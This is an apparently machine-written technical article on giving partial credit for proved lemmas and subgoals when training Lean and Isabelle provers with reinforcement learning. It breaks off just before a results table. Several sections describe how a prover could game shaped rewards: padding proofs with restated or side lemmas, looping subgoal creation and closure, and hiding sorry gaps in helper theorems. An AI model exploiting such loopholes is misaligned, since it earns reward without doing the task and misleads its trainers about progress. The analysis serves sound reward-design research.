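# Partial credit for proved subgoals and lemmas in reinforcement learning for formal theorem proving

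## Goals, lemmas and gaps: what a proof checker can tell a reward function

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language by people and, increasingly, by language models. The best known are Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq). Because the check is automatic, it can also be used to train language models. A model writes a proof, the proof assistant accepts or rejects it, and a learning algorithm makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. The reward is usually binary, with 1 for a complete accepted proof and 0 for anything else.

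This scheme works poorly for hard theorems because a model that never finishes a proof gets only zero rewards, even if most of its intermediate claims were right. Partial credit is reward, or extra weight in training, for the claims a model has proved when it has not proved the target theorem (the statement it set out to prove). Whether this credit helps the model learn anything useful depends first on what a checker can certify about an unfinished proof.

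### What the checker checks

A proof in Lean starts from a goal, which consists of hypotheses and a conclusion to prove from them. The user or model then issues commands called tactics. According to *Tactic Proofs* in The Lean Language Reference, a tactic either fails or replaces the goal with a list of subgoals whose proofs together prove the original. If the list is empty, the original goal is proved.

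Tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs, but nobody has to trust them, because a separate component called the kernel checks the proof terms they produce. A proof term is a complete record of the argument in Lean's logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in that logic. A faulty tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message, but it can't get a false theorem accepted. This property makes proof assistants attractive as a source of reward.

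The following Lean theorem, whose proof is unfinished, states that the square of an odd number is one more than a multiple of 8.

```lean
theorem odd_square (n k : ℤ) (hn : n = 2 * k + 1) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  have h1 : n ^ 2 - 1 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) := by
    rw [hn]; ring
  have h2 : 2 ∣ k * (k + 1) := by
    sorry
  have h3 : 8 ∣ 4 * (k * (k + 1)) := by
    omega
  rw [h1]
  exact h3
```

The first line states the theorem. In it, `n` and `k` are integers, the hypothesis `hn` makes `n` odd, and the conclusion after the colon uses `∣` for "divides". Each `have` introduces a lemma, an intermediate claim that the prover states itself. This splits the current goal in two, and the prover must first prove the lemma and can then use it as a hypothesis in the rest of the proof. The proof of `h1` substitutes `2 * k + 1` for `n` and uses the tactic `ring` for the algebra. The proof of `h3` uses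 `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, which takes `h2` from the hypotheses and multiplies it by 4. The last two lines combine `h1` and `h3`.

Here `sorry` stands in place of a proof of `h2`, so `h2` is a gap, a claim the proof assumes without proving.

### Proved, assumed, and proved relative to a gap

Lean compiles this file without an error and prints a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. Kyle Miller explained on the Lean community's forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024) that `sorry` invokes an axiom called `sorryAx`, which users treat as an unfinished proof only by convention. Lean's manual page *Axioms* adds that this axiom "can be used to prove anything", including false statements. Isabelle's `sorry` keyword has much the same effect. It registers a statement as a fact without a proof, as *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali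 and Ma, 2024) explains.

Of the three lemmas in `odd_square`, `h1` is proved outright, `h2` is a gap, and `h3` has a real proof that depends on `h2`. If `h2` were false, the proof of `h3` would still compile but would not establish `h3`.

A reward function has to recover these standings from Lean's output, and it can get them wrong in several ways. Suppose the prover moves `h2` out of the proof and states it as a separate theorem above `odd_square`, still with `sorry`. The warning now belongs to the helper theorem. Lean's editor shows a double check mark beside a proved theorem, and according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the mark appears even when something the theorem depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap by listing every axiom a declaration relies on, directly or through other results. A finished proof should show at most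 three standard axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`). If `sorryAx` is on the list, the proof or something it depends on has a gap.

That command works on whole declarations, so for `odd_square` it reports `sorryAx` without showing which of the lemmas inside are sound. To grade lemmas one by one, a training system has to extract each one and state it as a separate theorem. *DreamProver* (2026), a system that builds libraries of reusable lemmas, instructs a language model to turn every gap (`sorry`) in a proof sketch into a separate theorem, keeping the conclusions unchanged and adding earlier claims as hypotheses where they help.

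When earlier claims are supplied as hypotheses, the axiom list doesn't show whether those claims have been proved. Extracted this way, `h3` becomes "if 2 divides k(k + 1), then 8 divides 4k(k + 1)". This is true, and `#print axioms` shows no `sorryAx` for it, because a hypothesis is part of the statement and not an axiom. Yakov Pechersky gave the extreme case in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022). A lemma that takes `1 = 2` as a hypothesis and concludes `3 = 4` has a clean axiom list, but a lemma that draws the same conclusion from a separate lemma `1 = 2`, "proved" by `sorry`, has `sorryAx` in its list. A reward function that checks only the axiom list would therefore count `h3` as proved outright, so it needs its own record of which lemmas depend on which.

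It is sometimes useful to allow particular gaps in a proof. A conditional proof is one that the checker accepts if the lemmas it proposes are taken as given. Dong and colleagues, whose prover writes such proofs, call it locally correct, and globally correct once all those lemmas are proved too. `odd_square` as printed above is locally but not globally correct. The checking tool documented in Axiom Math's *verify_proof* supports this kind of test directly, since it takes the official statement, the candidate proof and an optional list of lemmas that may remain `sorry`.

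Passing the official statement separately also matters, because a model in training could otherwise earn its reward by proving an easier theorem under the same name. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. For high-stakes cases, it recommends a tool that rebuilds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy.

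The reward can also be too low, because training systems limit checking time and give zero to a correct proof that takes too long to check. Dong and colleagues, for example, allowed Isabelle 10 seconds per proof step.

### Why a hard theorem gives no signal

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns probabilities to texts, which here are proofs. In each training cycle, the policy samples some attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and an update shifts probability toward the attempts that did better than expected. An attempt's advantage measures how much better than expected it did. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward.

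*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the critic. The policy makes G attempts at the same theorem, and the group itself sets the standard. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of attempts with positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and a penalty known as the KL term holds the policy near a reference model.

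If exactly one of 32 attempts succeeds under a binary reward, its advantage is about 5.6, and each of the 31 failures gets about −0.18. The single success dominates the update, which is desirable. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the update only pulls the model toward the reference model. The same happens if all 32 succeed, though that matters less. *F-GRPO* (2026) states the general rule that identical rewards within a group yield no learning signal.

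A prover that succeeds on a given theorem once in a thousand tries will fail 32 times in a row about 97% of the time, so the method almost never gets a signal from such rare ability. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a Lean prover with GRPO and a binary reward, using 32 attempts per theorem. Their main source was Lean Workbook, a collection of about 140,000 statements that software had translated from ordinary mathematical prose. They kept only about 10,000 of these, all proved in an earlier search that used a great deal of compute, reasoning that unsolvable problems give no useful gradient. Even after this filtering, one pass of their default GRPO run over 9,600 training theorems produced proofs for 7,860. For the other 1,740, or 18%, all 32 attempts scored zero, although a program had already proved nearly all of these theorems.

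*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) measured the share of problems in a batch on which every attempt fails, and found a correlation of −0.86 with the model's performance across checkpoints. This correlation could arise without those failures affecting performance, since a weaker model will both score lower and fail every attempt on more problems. The computation spent on those attempts is wasted in either case.

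Even so, binary reward has remained common. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), for example, used it with GRPO. The great advantage of binary reward is that it can reward only a finished proof.

### Where partial credit can go

If an attempt at `odd_square` ends as printed above, with `h2` still open, it receives no reward under a binary scheme. A designer who wants to give partial credit for `h1` has to decide which part of the model's output should receive it, and that choice affects what the model learns.

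The credit can go to the lemma's own proof, in which case the system uses the statement of `h1` and its two-tactic proof as a separate training example. Dong and colleagues do this in Isabelle, where a correct lemma earns a reward of 1 even if the proof of the main theorem fails. On its own, such an example makes the model better at proving statements like `h1`, but not at proposing them.

The credit can instead go to the attempt that contained the lemma. This does reward the model for thinking of `h1`, but a single score for the whole attempt also reinforces any later mistakes. Finer schemes try to separate the good steps from the bad. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use Lean's error reports to score each tactic in an attempt. They state that a tactic can be sound and still contribute nothing to closing the proof.

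A third design rewards the choice of decomposition, meaning the set of lemmas together with the proof of the target theorem that assumes them. In the example, it would give credit for reducing the problem to `h1`, `h2` and `h3`, regardless of who proves them. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that proves computer programs correct, scores each decomposition between 0 and 1 before any of its lemmas is proved.

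When GRPO assigns partial credit to whole attempts, even a small amount can strongly affect training on theorems where every attempt fails, which are the theorems that motivate partial credit. Suppose four attempts fail, but one contains a proved lemma worth 0.01. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the lemma reward cancels out. That attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, the same as if it had been the only complete proof in the group. (Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, but this matters only for much smaller rewards.) Since partial credit is the only signal when every attempt fails, the model learns whatever that credit rewards.

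A reward function that gives partial credit for proved lemmas might reward some that were not worth stating, because the kernel checks only that a lemma follows from its assumptions.

A prover could add the line `have r : n = 2 * k + 1 := hn` to the example. This line is a restatement, since it repeats the hypothesis `hn` under a new name. Lean accepts it, the axiom list is clean, and a reward that counts proved lemmas goes up. A restatement can also copy the target theorem. If the prover writes `have t : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by sorry` and then `exact t`, the proof is locally correct but makes no progress.

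A line such as `have s : 0 ≤ n ^ 2 := sq_nonneg n` is harder to object to, because it is true, has a proof, and adds a fact that is not among the hypotheses. But the proof of `odd_square` does not need it. It is a side lemma, and a model can produce any number of these because there are endless easy facts about squares to prove. Some side lemmas might help prove another theorem later, which is one reason people disagree about whether to reward them.

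The remaining worry is that counting proved lemmas can overstate progress even when every lemma is relevant. In `odd_square`, two of the three lemmas have proofs, so a simple count would call the work two-thirds done. But `h1` is routine algebra and `h3` is multiplication by 4. The unproved lemma, `h2`, contains the only idea in the argument, which is that one of two neighbouring integers must be even. That idea is easy, but a prover facing a hard theorem can also prove the routine lemmas and leave a gap as hard as the theorem itself, and the checker's report will look the same.

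## Paying for each goal closed or each correct step during an attempt

The simplest form of partial credit gives a small reward whenever the proof seems to move forward, for example when a subgoal closes or a tactic runs without an error, and a larger one if the attempt ends in a complete proof. It ignores how hard a lemma was. Researchers call this reward shaping. It takes little extra computation because the proof assistant already reports open goals and errors. However, a prover can sometimes collect the small rewards without getting any closer to a proof.

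### TacticZero's rewards

Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021), in *TacticZero*, trained an early prover of this kind in HOL4, a proof assistant whose tactics split goals into subgoals much as Lean's do. The prover saw only the statements of its training theorems and had to find the proofs itself. At each step it picked a set of open goals that would together prove the theorem, took the first goal in that set, and chose a tactic for it. It also kept all earlier sets, so it could go back to one of them when it got stuck. The rewards were:

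- 0.1 for a step that produced new subgoals
- 0.2 for a step that closed a subgoal
- −0.1 for any other step, such as a tactic that failed or changed nothing
- −5 at the end of a failed attempt
- 5 for a proof, or 15 if the prover's past success rate on that theorem was not above average

An attempt could last 50 steps, and the discount factor was 0.99, so each step of delay made a reward worth 1% less.

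A step that creates a subgoal and a step that closes it earn 0.3 together. A failed attempt runs to the limit of 50 steps and receives a penalty of −5, and each step that achieves nothing loses 0.1. The prover breaks even if it creates and closes subgoals for 40 of the 50 steps, because the 20 pairs earn 6 and the other 10 steps lose 1. If it does this for all 50 steps, it earns 7.5 and finishes at +2.5 without a proof. Discounting raises this total to about 2.9, because the penalty comes last and shrinks the most.

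Whether this could happen depends on the tactics. TacticZero had nine: `drule`, `irule`, `fs`, `metis_tac`, `rw`, `simp`, `Induct_on`, `eq_tac` and `strip_tac`. None of them lets the prover state its own lemma, so new subgoals can only come from splitting or transforming existing goals. Repeated induction could conceivably supply them. Induction on a number n splits a claim into the case n = 0 and a general step. If the prover closes the first case and applies induction again to what remains, it may split off n = 1, then n = 2, and each case may be easy even if the prover can't prove the general claim. But the remaining goal would grow each time, and each tactic had only 0.1 seconds to run.

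An easier trick might be for the prover to go back to an older stored set of goals and close the same subgoal again. Under the published rules, every tactic that works adds a new set. Unless the program discards duplicates, one step that creates an easy subgoal and 49 that each close it would earn a total of 9.9. The penalty reduces this to 4.9, almost as much as the 5 for proving an easy theorem.

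Wu and colleagues recognized this danger in general terms. They say that the negative final reward reduces the prover's tendency to accumulate irrelevant progress, and that repeating a tactic on the same goal eventually changes nothing and so incurs a penalty of 0.1. They report no prover that exploited the rewards. Complete proofs were also feasible in their experiment, since they used only theorems known to be provable with the nine tactics, and the proofs TacticZero found in testing averaged five steps.

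The −5 penalty for failure is a weaker safeguard on harder theorems. It makes every failure worse than a success, but it is the same for all failures. If the prover never proves a theorem, subtracting 5 from every attempt's reward leaves the average update unchanged, so the small rewards alone determine what the prover learns from that theorem.

TacticZero proved 132 of 268 test theorems, against 112 for three conventional automated provers combined. Wu and colleagues' ablation study compared search strategies but didn't vary the rewards, so these results don't show whether the small rewards helped.

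### The objection to hand-made payments

Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024), in *QEDCartographer*, object to the whole approach, arguing that hand-designed rewards often lead a model to trigger the same reward over and over. In their first Coq example, a prover rewarded for simplifying the goal might learn to run only `exfalso`, which replaces the goal with "False". That is as simple as a statement can be, but it follows only from contradictory hypotheses. In their second, a prover punished for errors might learn to keep running `simpl`, a simplification tactic that cannot fail, even when it makes no progress.

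These examples are thought experiments, and neither would work against TacticZero, which has no `exfalso` and gives a penalty of 0.1 for a step that changes nothing. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues accept that restricting a prover can help in this way, but point out that every restriction also reduces the number of theorems it can prove. Current Lean provers have no such restriction. They can use `have` to state any lemma, so at TacticZero's reward rates a prover could earn 0.3 by stating and proving the side lemma 0 ≤ n², then do the same with another easy fact. QEDCartographer learns a value estimate for each goal and multiplies the estimates instead of giving these rewards, so the value gained by closing a subgoal never exceeds the value lost by creating it.

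The same problem appeared earlier outside theorem proving. *ELLA* (2021), which gives an agent a bonus for each relevant small task it completes, cites an experiment in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its goal, collecting reward on every lap. ELLA subtracts the bonuses at the last step of a successful attempt, so that a success has the same return with or without them. It does not do this for failed attempts, because every failure would then return zero and the bonuses would lose much of their use. Designers of rewards for provers must likewise choose between subtracting the bonuses from failed attempts, which restores the binary reward, and keeping them, which lets a prover collect reward without finishing a proof.

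There is a known way to stop loops from paying. Kim and Yun discuss a result from 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell, in which the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Under the assumptions of that result, such payments do not change which behaviour is best. If the potential is minus the number of open goals and γ is 1, creating a subgoal costs 1 and closing it earns 1, so the pair earns nothing. TacticZero paid for both steps.

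Another approach is to penalize every step. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) trains a prover for Tamarin, a tool that analyses security protocols, with a base reward of −1 per step. It takes this idea from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean. Extra penalties apply to slow steps and to steps that increase the number of applicable proof methods. Looping therefore reduces the total reward, and creating and closing a needless subgoal reduces it by at least 2. However, the flat penalty gives no credit for a lemma proved in a failed attempt.

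Some systems use the number of open goals directly. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) feeds Lean's count of remaining goals back to the prover during training, and notes that a tactic can raise the count, lower it or leave it unchanged. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested a reward based on the count for each tactic:

R = max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

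A tactic that reduces the number of open goals from two to one earns 0.5, and one that closes the last goal earns 1. Splitting a goal earns zero, however useful the split is, but it isn't penalized either, so a prover can gain 0.5 by splitting one goal into two and then closing the easier one.

In that experiment, training with a plain success-or-failure reward raised a 7-billion-parameter prover's success rate on test theorems from 63.1% to 68.4%. Training with the goal-count reward gave a slightly lower rate than the plain reward. This is only one comparison, but it directly tests whether rewarding closed goals helps.

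*Granularity in Reward Shaping for Automated Theorem Proving Without Prior Knowledge* (Sena, 2025), a Stanford course report, compared two reward schemes in a simulated version of Lean with two elementary theorems and 18 tactics. Both rewarded steps that matched a proof fixed in advance, and one also gave more reward for critical steps and penalized time. With this more detailed scheme, the prover learned faster and did better when it was allowed few steps. When it was allowed more steps, it did as well with the simpler scheme, and sometimes better. Real provers don't have the proof in advance, so this is weak evidence about them.

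### Scoring each tactic from Lean's error reports

Kim and Yun are much more cautious about rewarding correct steps. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. If the proof fails, even the correct tactics before the first error in the text get a small penalty of −0.05, while the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1.

They combine these scores with the ordinary outcome reward. GRPO gives each token (a word or piece of a word) the advantage of the whole attempt. On the first token of each tactic, Kim and Yun add the tactic's score minus the group's success rate:

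advantage = outcome advantage + (tactic score − success rate)

Each group has four attempts. If one succeeds, the outcome advantage is about 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The extra term is 0.75 for tactics in the successful proof, −0.30 for correct steps in a failed one, and −0.35 for steps from the first error onwards. If all four fail, the outcome advantage is zero, leaving only the extra term, which is −0.05 for the correct steps and −0.10 for the rest. The tactic scores stay small because they are not divided by the group's standard deviation, unlike the lemma reward in the previous section's example.

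The scores are not summed over an attempt either, so a prover can't offset a failure by adding easy lemmas. Each extra lemma brings its own small penalty. Kim and Yun also tried summing the rewards of later steps, as TacticZero does, but found training less stable and the results worse on all four of their test measures.

Cancelling credit after the first error means that a correct lemma placed later earns nothing for being correct. Suppose the prover makes a mistake in the proof of `h1` in `odd_square`. Lean reports the error and continues checking the rest of the file. The proof of `h3` does not use `h1`, so it is still sound given `h2`, but its tactics score −0.1, the same as the faulty tactic. If the prover had written `h2` and `h3` first, their correct steps would have scored −0.05.

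Kim and Yun justify the rule by arguing that a language model writes from left to right, so everything after an error builds on it. That is too strong for a proof made of separate lemmas, but their experiment supports the rule. Without it, the prover scored 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points lower on all four measures, though the standard deviations were as high as 0.9.

The rule also treats a gap as a correct step. Since `sorry` causes only a warning, every tactic in `odd_square`, including `sorry`, scores −0.05 if the system counts the proof as failed. Tactics in attempts that exceed the 15-second checking limit score higher, at zero. When all four attempts fail, the update therefore slightly discourages an attempt made of correct steps but has no such effect on one that timed out.

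For a lemma, the first token is `have`, so the tactic score affects whether the prover states a lemma at that point more than which lemma it states. Kim and Yun tried spreading the score over all tokens of the tactic, including the lemma's statement, and got lower results on all four measures.

### What the tactic scores added

Kim and Yun trained two provers on 10,000 statements and tested them on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. The table gives pass@32 and pass@64, the percentages of theorems proved within 32 and 64 attempts.

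| Prover and reward | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean before this training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Outcome only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Outcome and tactic scores | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| The same, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (fine-tuned) before this training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
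| Outcome only | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Outcome and tactic scores | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Training with tactic scores did better than outcome-only training in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, which fits Kim and Yun's claim of an advantage "in most settings". The gains are small, from 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. MiniF2F's test set has 244 problems, so a gain of 1.4 points is three or four problems. Some standard deviations are nearly as large as the gains.

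The fourth row is the most relevant to partial credit because that run gave none. Every tactic in a failed proof scored −0.1, whether or not it was correct. The prover still beat outcome-only training on MiniF2F, by 2.0 points with 32 attempts and 0.8 with 64. Most of the MiniF2F gain may therefore come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic rather than from distinguishing correct steps from faulty ones. That distinction seems to matter more on ProofNet, where removing it lowered the score by about one point at both settings. For STP-Lean, training on tactic scores alone did worse than combining them with the outcome reward. With 64 attempts, the model trained on tactic scores alone reached 56.8% on MiniF2F, about the same as before training.

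Kim and Yun also describe a failure that the scores did not catch. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. Their trained prover wrote nine lemmas that each just substituted particular numbers into the equation. It then called `omega`, which cannot reason about an unknown function, and the proof failed. The lemmas got a smaller penalty than the call to `omega`, the same one that useful steps before an error would have received, because Lean reported no errors in them.

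### Counting solved lemmas

Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Bourbaki*, pay for lemmas that the prover proposes itself. Their system keeps a stack of goals with the target theorem at the bottom. When the prover states a lemma, the lemma goes on top, and the prover works on it until it is proved. At each step the reward is

R(theorem) + λ · R(current goal)

where R is 1 if the step solves that goal and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the value of a lemma. Zimmer and colleagues say that these lemmas "are not required to complete the original goal", so the formula also pays for side lemmas. With λ = 0.1 and no discounting, a dozen solved lemmas would earn 1.2, while a direct proof of the theorem would earn 1.1.

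Zimmer and colleagues used existing models with a tree search and did not train a model with this reward. The search explores many partial proofs and spends more time on the promising ones, rating each by its depth and the number of lemmas solved. Because the ratings are not used for training, a misleading one can waste search time on a theorem but cannot reinforce bad behavior in the model.

Using two models together and 512 attempts, the system solved 26 of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench. The best earlier model of that size had solved 23 with 1,024 attempts. In a closer comparison, with 128 attempts and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter model alone, the search raised the number solved from 15 to 23. With STP as the model, it solved one more problem at each of two budgets. These comparisons test the whole search method, so they don't show how much the lemma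 count contributed.

A partial score can have little to do with how much has been proved. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-Prover-V2 Reward Functions* documents a library function that gives an incomplete Lean proof between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on how many tactics it uses, and a complete one at least 0.5. A second function adds up to 0.3 for using subgoals and up to 0.2 for the depth of the proof's structure. DeepSeek used a binary reward to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2 itself.

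The documentation's example is an induction proof of a formula for the sum of the first n natural numbers. The case n = 0 has a one-word proof, the general step is `sorry`, and the example score is 0.25. The theorem as written is false. In Lean, `range n` runs from 0 to n − 1, so for n = 1 the sum is 0, while the formula gives 1. The general step therefore has no proof. Even if it had one, 0.25 would be generous, since that step is nearly all the work. Fireworks AI also gives an example score of 0.85 to a longer answer that claims to prove the same false theorem in full. Lean would reject that answer, and a binary reward would give it zero.

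## Training on proved lemmas when the theorem stays unproved

When a prover writes its lemmas inside one long proof, the reward function has to identify the sound parts of a failed attempt. Kim and Yun use Lean's error reports for this, but a correct lemma loses credit if it comes after a mistake. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the lemmas out of the proof. Their prover, ProD-RL, states each lemma as a separate theorem and proves it in its own attempt. It then trains on the lemma's proof even if the original theorem stays unproved. Dong and colleagues compare this to how mathematicians make progress on an open problem by proving standalone lemmas.

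### From a proof to a tree of lemmas

In ProD-RL, the model generates a whole Isabelle proof at once, rather than one tactic at a time based on the current goals. At any point in the proof, it can propose a lemma by putting the statement between two special markers. The rest of the proof can then use the lemma as a known fact.

One example comes from a library about infinite lists and sets. The theorem, `icard_insert_if`, gives the size of a set A after adding an element x. The size stays the same if x was already in A, and otherwise goes up by one (for an infinite set it stays at infinity). The model proposed a lemma for each case:

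- if x ∉ A, then |A ∪ {x}| = |A| + 1
- if x ∈ A, then |A ∪ {x}| = |A|

The model then derived the theorem from the two lemmas in one line. This decomposition is correct but easy to find, since the theorem's statement already has the form "if x ∈ A, then …, else …". The second lemma is immediate because adding x changes nothing, so nearly all the remaining work is in the first. Dong and colleagues note that their examples lean toward easier theorems because harder ones are difficult to examine by hand.

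The model tries to prove each lemma in the same way and may propose further lemmas. This produces a tree with the target theorem at the root, where the children of each statement are the lemmas proposed in its proof. The system limits the tree to depth 3 in training and depth 2 in testing. At the maximum depth, the model must write proofs without lemmas.

To check whether a proof in the tree is locally correct, the system gives each proposed lemma the placeholder proof `sorry` and runs Isabelle on the remaining steps. A proof is globally correct if it is locally correct and its lemmas, along with any lemmas proposed in their proofs, also have locally correct proofs. A lemma proposed in one attempt can be proved in another. Listing the deepest lemmas first turns a globally correct tree into an ordinary Isabelle proof.

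A lemma can use the same definitions and background library as its parent, but it can't use the other lemmas proposed with it unless its own statement assumes them. In `odd_square`, the example from the first section, the proof of `h3` therefore couldn't use the unproved `h2` unless `h3` included it as a hypothesis.

### Learning the format from human proofs

Dong and colleagues started with Llemma 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics, and fine-tuned it on 312,000 examples from Isabelle's built-in library and the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a public collection of Isabelle proofs.

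AFP files usually state supporting lemmas before the theorem, and many previous provers could use these lemmas, even those written only to help prove that theorem. Dong and colleagues hid such lemmas from the model. In the human proofs used for training, they inserted each lemma's statement just before the step that needs it, so that the model could learn to propose lemmas. They also added a second version of each such example with the lemmas already given, which teaches the model to use lemmas it didn't propose.

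To see how much harder this made the task, they trained a separate model with the human lemmas in view. With four attempts per theorem, it proved 39.7% of the test theorems when it could see the lemmas and 35.7% when it could not. The four-point difference suggests roughly how much a prover might gain if it had to find the lemmas itself.

### One round of training

Reinforcement learning ran for 20 rounds, each with 5,000 theorems drawn at random from a pool of 104,000. Every proof starts with a marker that indicates whether it will propose lemmas. The system computes the model's probability of choosing the "lemmas" marker for each theorem in the batch, and forces that marker for the half with the highest probabilities. For the other half, the model samples the marker from its own probabilities. Whenever the model writes a proof with lemmas, it also writes one without.

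Forcing the model to propose lemmas is a form of exploration, since a model that rarely proposes lemmas rarely learns which ones are useful. The exploration is mild because the system forces proposals on the theorems where the model was already most inclined to make them.

The system also has the model prove the lemmas in the human proof of each theorem, so some of the lemmas in training were written by people. This helps explain why only 37.7% of the lemmas that the model proved during training were new, meaning they were not in the dataset. Some of the lemmas counted as new are rewordings of lemmas from the library. (Dong and colleagues also give 37.7% as the share of new lemmas in the replay buffer, the store of past examples from which the model trains.)

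Isabelle then checks whether each proof is locally correct. Two filters remove lemmas that directly imply the theorem and lemmas that the theorem's proof does not need. A proof gets a reward of 1 if it is globally correct and 0 otherwise.

These rewards do not set the weights in the prover's update directly. Instead, they train a second model to produce a value estimate V for any statement, which predicts how likely the current prover is to prove it. The prover then trains on each proof with the weight

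w = γ^h · V(l₁) · V(l₂) · … · V(l_k)

where h is the length of the proof, l₁ to l_k are the lemmas it proposes, and γ is e^(−0.0005), just below 1. If the proof is not locally correct, w is 0. If it proposes no lemmas, only the length penalty γ^h remains.

The weight determines how strongly the update raises the probability of that proof. No weight is negative, so the model in effect imitates its own accepted proofs and ignores the rest, although Dong and colleagues describe the update as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Small credits also stay small, unlike in GRPO, so a proof with weight 0.01 counts a hundredth as much as one with weight 1.

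### What the weights reward

Suppose the prover proposes `h1` and `h2` to prove `odd_square` and correctly derives the theorem from them. It then proves `h1` but not `h2`. The value estimates are 0.9 for `h1` and 0.3 for `h2`. The table shows the weight of each training example, leaving out the length penalty. It also shows the weights under expert iteration, a simpler method in which a model trains on its own successful proofs, all weighted equally, and then generates new ones.

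| Training example | ProD-RL | Expert iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of `h1` | 1 | 1 |
| Failed proof of `h2` | 0 | 0 |
| Proof of the theorem, proposing `h1` and `h2` | 0.27 | 0 |
| The same proof, with `h1` and `h2` given | 1 | 1 |

The proof of `h1` gets full weight whether or not the theorem is proved, because the method treats every statement in the tree as a theorem of its own. This doesn't depend on the value estimates. Dong and colleagues note that expert iteration amounts to replacing w with 1 for a globally correct proof and 0 for anything else. Since `h1` has a globally correct proof, expert iteration on the same tree would train on it too.

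The value estimates change the credit for the decomposition, in the third row. The parent proof gets a weight of 0.27 because its lemmas look fairly provable, even though the prover failed to prove one of them, `h2`. If the prover had proved `h2` on this attempt, the weight would have been the same. The result on `h2` affects the parent only later, by training the value estimate. Dong and colleagues chose this to reduce the variance of the updates, since otherwise a good decomposition would get full credit or none depending on whether the prover happened to prove every lemma on that attempt.

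The drawback is that the parent's credit depends on how accurate the value estimates are. If the value model rates a false lemma at 0.6, the prover learns to propose that lemma until enough failed attempts lower the estimate. Failed attempts don't show whether a lemma is false or is true but too hard for the current prover. Both kinds of lemma should end up with low values, so the weights favor decompositions into lemmas the prover can already prove.

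The fourth row comes from the second version of each locally correct proof, which the system adds as it did during fine-tuning. This version proposes no lemmas, so the formula has no value estimates with which to lower its weight. The prover therefore also practises deriving theorems from lemmas that may be false. These derivations are still valid given the lemmas, and they are useful practice if the lemmas resemble ones the prover will later be able to prove.

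Each extra lemma multiplies the weight by a number below 1, so five lemmas with estimates of 0.9 multiply it by 0.59. Length has a much smaller effect, since it takes about 210 extra units, presumably tokens, to reduce the weight as much as one lemma with an estimate of 0.9. If the prover can prove a theorem directly, a direct proof will usually get more weight than a decomposition. This discourages pointless lemmas, and it may be one reason why the system needs to force proposals. But failed direct attempts get weight 0, so if they all fail, only decompositions can get any weight.

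No factor in the weight measures how hard a lemma was to prove. A short proof gets slightly more weight than a long one. The model can also finish a step by calling Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that searches for a proof. A lemma that Sledgehammer proves in one call therefore gets nearly full weight, although the model learns little from the proof beyond making that call.

Proving such a lemma does not always earn credit for proposing it. The prover learns to propose lemmas only from parent proofs that are locally correct, so an easy lemma in a broken proof adds training data without encouraging the prover to propose more like it. TacticZero did not separate the two, because its rewards for closed subgoals went to the same attempt that had created the subgoals.

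Dong and colleagues describe their method, ProD-RL, as an instance of hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for agents that rarely reach their goals. If a robot arm pushes a puck to the wrong place, the system stores the attempt as a successful attempt to push it there. Similarly, a failed proof of a theorem in ProD-RL can contain successful proofs of lemmas. The comparison is a little loose, because the robot's system chooses the new goal after the attempt, while the prover states its lemma first and may fail to prove it. In both cases, the agent practises on goals it can already reach, which helps with the original goal only if they are related to it.

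### How much the prover improved

Dong and colleagues tested four models, two that could propose lemmas and two that could not. After fine-tuning, they trained one model from each pair with reinforcement learning. "AFP test" contains about 4,300 theorems from parts of the archive that the training material never refers to. "AFP 2023" contains about 2,000 theorems submitted too late for Llemma to have seen them. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved within 16 attempts on these two sets, and within 64 attempts on the competition problems in MiniF2F.

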